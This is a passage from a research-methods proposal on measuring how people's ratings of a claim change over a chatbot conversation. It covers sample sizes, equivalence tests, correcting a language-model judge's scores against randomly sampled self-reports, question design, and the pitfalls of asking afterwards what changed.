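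Detecting a 5-point effect would take 1,960 participants, in five groups of 392. Detecting a 2-point effect would take 2,450 people in each of the every-turn and end-only groups, but the other three groups could stay at 392, for a total of 6,076. The first three estimates on the average trajectory would then have 95% confidence intervals of about ±2.5 points, and the last, which comes from the larger end-only group, would have one of about ±1 point.

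Changes from one turn to the next are harder to estimate because different people answer at each turn. With groups of 392, the interval for such a change extends 3.5 points either way. If the same 392 people had answered at both turns and their answers correlated at 0.8, it would extend only about 1.6 points. Asking each person only once avoids the distortion that repeated questions can cause, but it estimates the trajectory less precisely.

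Using the ratings from days before can make the estimate more precise. If they correlate at 0.6 with the final ratings, the researchers need only 64% as many people, or about 251 per group instead of 392. To detect a 5-point difference between two effects, the full Solomon comparison needs 784 people in each of its four groups, or 3,136 in total. That is four times as many as the two-group comparison needs without the earlier ratings.

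### Why finding no difference is not enough

Suppose the study has 392 people per group and the every-turn group finishes 2 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.5 to 1.5. The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero, but this doesn't show that asking is harmless. The data are also compatible with a loss of 5 points, a quarter of the 20 points by which the conversation moved people. A study of this size would miss a real 2-point effect about four times in five.

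An equivalence test assumes that asking matters unless the data show otherwise. Before collecting data, the researchers decide how large an effect they could tolerate, say 3 points in either direction. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the effect, and if all of it lies between −3 and 3, they can rule out anything larger. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method consists of two tests, one for each limit, each with a 5% error rate.) In the example, the interval runs from −4.9 to 0.9, so the study has shown neither that asking matters nor that it doesn't.

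With 5,000 people per group, a difference of −1.2 would have a 90% interval from about −2.0 to −0.4. This result would be statistically significant and would also pass the equivalence test. Asking would have an effect, but one that the researchers had decided in advance was too small to matter.

If asking has no effect, an equivalence test with limits of 3 points needs about 1,190 people per group for 80% power. The test needs about 430 per group with limits of 5 points, and about 2,680 with limits of 2 points. The right limit depends on the size of the effect the researchers want to measure. A distortion of 3 points might be tolerable in a study of a conversation that moves people by 20 points, but not in a comparison of two messages whose effects differ by 2.

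### Correcting a judge with a random sample of answers

Asking fewer people during the chat leaves many conversations without a rating. A language-model judge can score every conversation, and comparing its scores with the ratings from people who did answer shows how far off the judge is on average.

Suppose 1,000 people finish the second turn without having rated the claim during the chat. The software picks 200 of them at random and asks for a rating. The judge reads all 1,000 conversations up to that point and gives an average score of 58. Among the 200 people who answered, the reports average 52 and the judge's scores average 57, so the judge is 5 points too high. The corrected average is

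58 + (52 − 57) = 53

In general, the estimate is the average judge score over all conversations, plus the average of (report − judge score) among the people who answered. The same sum can be written as 52 + (58 − 57). The judge scored the 200 people one point less favourable, on average, than everyone together, so the estimate is their average report plus one point.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops this kind of correction for many statistics, including averages, medians and regression coefficients, and shows how to calculate valid confidence intervals for them. The paper notes that survey statisticians have long used the version for averages, known as the difference estimator. Its formula, which is also unbiased, takes the judge's average only from conversations without a report. In this example, the judge's average for those 800 conversations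 would be 58.25, giving a corrected average of 53.25.

The method makes no assumption about how accurate the judge is, but it requires the people who answer to be a random sample. If people could skip the question, those who felt unsure might do so, and the judge's error among those who answered would not represent its error among everyone. The same problem would arise if the software asked only people whose messages seemed to show a change of mind.

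The judge must also read only text from before the question, since people may match their replies to a rating they have just given. If this matching made the judge's error among the 200 look like 2 points instead of 5, the corrected average would be 56. For the same reason, each rating should come after the person replies to the chatbot's message.

Finally, the method treats self-reports as the standard. If politeness makes people report 5 points more agreement than they privately feel, the corrected average will be 5 points too high, however many conversations the judge reads. The correction also applies only to averages. For example, subtracting 5 from Jonas's score of 75 would give 70, but his belief was still 20.

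### When the judge adds precision

The simple correction makes the estimate more precise only if the gap between report and judge score varies less from person to person than the reports do. When the judge's scores are as spread out as the reports, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between scores and reports, and a lower correlation makes the estimate less precise.

Researchers can avoid that loss by giving the judge less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every judge score by a chosen number. With a weight of 0.4, the example becomes 52 + 0.4 × (58 − 57) = 52.4. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, and with a suitable one it is at least as precise as the reports alone. For 200 reports, 1,000 conversations and a standard deviation of 25 for both reports and scores, the 95% confidence intervals would extend this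 far in either direction:

| Correlation between reports and judge scores | Reports alone | Simple correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

A perfect judge would make the estimate as precise as if all 1,000 people had answered, but real judges may be closer to the top row. In the everyday-advice conversations that Shen and colleagues studied, the judges' estimates of how much people's views had changed had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the actual changes. A judge that also reads someone's first rating will predict their later level better than that, but the first rating could improve the estimate without any judge. The conversation text helps only to the extent that it adds information missing from the first rating.

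*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that planning a study as if every judge score were a report makes the study look more powerful than it is and leads to samples that are too small. The paper's formulas for the required number of people reduce to the ordinary ones when the judge's predictions carry no information.

In the five-group study, the number of usable conversations shrinks as the chat goes on. To estimate the average after the second turn, researchers can use conversations from the second-turn, third-turn and end-only groups, who had not rated the claim before then. After the third turn, they can use only the third-turn and end-only groups. After the fourth, everyone has answered and the judge can add nothing. A large end-only group would therefore make the test of the effect of asking more precise and provide more conversations for the first three turns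 in which people have not yet rated the claim.

The judge's average error may also differ between turns, for example if people concede points politely at first and state their views more bluntly later. Researchers should therefore calculate a separate correction for each turn, and for each chatbot if they compare several.

If researchers train the judge on answers from the same study, its errors on those answers will look too small. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, adapted the correction to this situation and found it consistently more precise than setting aside some answers for training. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) extends the correction to studies in which researchers choose strategically whom to ask. For example, the software might ask 50% of people whose messages are hard for the judge to interpret and 10% of the others. This still meets the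 requirement for random asking as long as everyone has a known chance of being asked, because the analysis can give more weight to people who were less likely to be asked.

### How to put the question

Researchers must also decide who asks the question. In the proposal, it appears in a panel beside the chat, under the research team's name, with a note that the chatbot can't see the answer. If the chatbot asked, some people might raise their number out of politeness, because they would be giving it to the party that had just argued with them. The choice of a panel relies on an analogy with the idea that people conform less when nobody can identify their judgement. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning people to be asked in the panel or by the chatbot, and comparing both groups with the end-only group.

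Hiding the answers from the chatbot has a firmer basis, because a chatbot can't respond to a rating it doesn't receive. Even then, the question may change what people write and therefore how the chatbot replies, so the effect of asking includes any change in the conversation. Jiang and colleagues' personalized chatbot received each person's initial position along with other information, so that study doesn't isolate the effect of providing a rating to the chatbot. When a company's chatbot normally collects and uses such ratings, a realistic study should provide them.

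A slider produces ratings that researchers can subtract and average. Shen and colleagues chose a 0-to-100 slider because a scale with few points can miss small shifts and leaves people near either end without room to move. Asking people to describe their current views in words would reveal more, such as whether a concession was sincere, but research on self-generated arguments suggests that composing an answer may also persuade them. That research did not compare sliders with open questions during a chat, so applying it here is also an analogy. The proposal uses the slider during the chat and leaves the open questions until after the final rating, so that they can't influence it.

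In the 2025 study *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, people rated a claim, read a response from an AI system and rated the claim again on a slider that showed their first answer. Seeing that answer helps people report a small change accurately, since they don't have to remember it, but it also reminds them of a position they might want to stay consistent with. The proposal starts with an empty slider each time, although hiding earlier answers made no difference in the clue experiment when the questions followed one another immediately.

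Decoys, statements the researchers have no interest in, can make the target claim less conspicuous. Shen and colleagues began their study with distractor questions for a similar purpose. There is some evidence from another field that disguising a measurement works. French and colleagues describe research in which people walked more when they wore a step counter they could read, but not a sealed one that the researchers called a "posture monitor". Such a disguise needs approval from an ethics committee, and researchers should explain it to participants as soon as they can.

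Decoys are useful in the survey days before the chat, where the rush-hour charge is one of twelve statements. Once the chatbot has started arguing for the charge, two extra statements about school uniforms and recycling would not hide the study's interest in the charge, and they would take extra time to answer. Decoys related to the charge would be worse, because they could give people new arguments. The proposal therefore asks only about the target claim during the chat.

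The gap of several days is partly a guess. Spacing the questions further apart did not help in the survey experiments, but those surveys lasted only minutes. People probably remember less after several days, though some will not return for the chat and others may change their minds in the meantime.

### Asking afterwards what changed

Researchers could avoid interrupting the chat by asking people at the end how their views had changed. However, *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) shows that people asked whether a message made them more or less favourable to a claim often answer a different question.

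Graham and Coppock begin with a 2017 poll from Alabama, which asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct had made them more or less likely to support a Republican candidate for the Senate. Of the 575 people polled, 29% said "more likely". Few of them can have liked him better because of the allegations. They were probably saying that they supported him anyway. Graham and Coppock call it response substitution when people answer a question about change by reporting their level of support.

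To test this explanation, they let some people state their level of support before the question about change. The share who reported any change fell by 10 percentage points. Fewer people used the question about change to say where they stood, because they had already done so.

The researchers' alternative, the counterfactual format, replaces the question about change with two questions about level of support. People first say how strongly they support something, then how they would have answered if they had not received a certain piece of information. The researchers subtract the second answer from the first. In one version, only a random half of the participants receive the information before the first question. Comparing the two halves' first answers gives the actual average effect of the information, which the researchers can use to check the effect people report.

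One of the tests concerned Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a Democratic colleague accused of sexual harassment. When Graham and Coppock asked directly about change, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. In the experiment, however, the accusation lowered Republicans' support by 2.01 points on a seven-point scale and had no detectable effect among Democrats, who gave him little support in any case. The counterfactual questions produced estimates of −1.07 for Republicans and −0.49 for Democrats, which were closer to the experimental results but still wrong for both.

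Across ten pieces of information and two parties, the question about change gave the wrong direction of effect in 12 of 20 comparisons, and the counterfactual format did so in three. According to the published *Errata*, in two of those three neither the counterfactual estimate nor the experimental one clearly differed from zero. In the third, Democrats believed the accusation against Cornish had affected them, but the experiment found no sign that it had. The counterfactual estimate differed significantly from the experimental one in six comparisons. Graham and Coppock therefore treat the answers as people's beliefs about what influenced them, not as measurements of the influence.

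In the chat study, people in the end-only group could answer such questions after their final rating. The software would show them the conversation up to the second turn and ask how they would have rated the charge if it had stopped there. This would give a complete trajectory for each person without interrupting the conversation. But Graham and Coppock tested single pieces of information rather than turns of a conversation. They also cite long-term studies in which people remembered their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they had been. Jonas, whose final rating is 65, might say he would have answered 45 after the second turn, when he would actually have answered 20, and this would make his sudden change look gradual.

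Researchers can check for this bias by comparing the randomized groups. If people in the end-only group reconstruct an average of 57 for the second turn, while those who answered at the time averaged 53, memory has shifted the reconstructions about halfway towards the final average of 60. Researchers could run the same check at the first and third turns before deciding how far to trust anyone's reconstructed trajectory.
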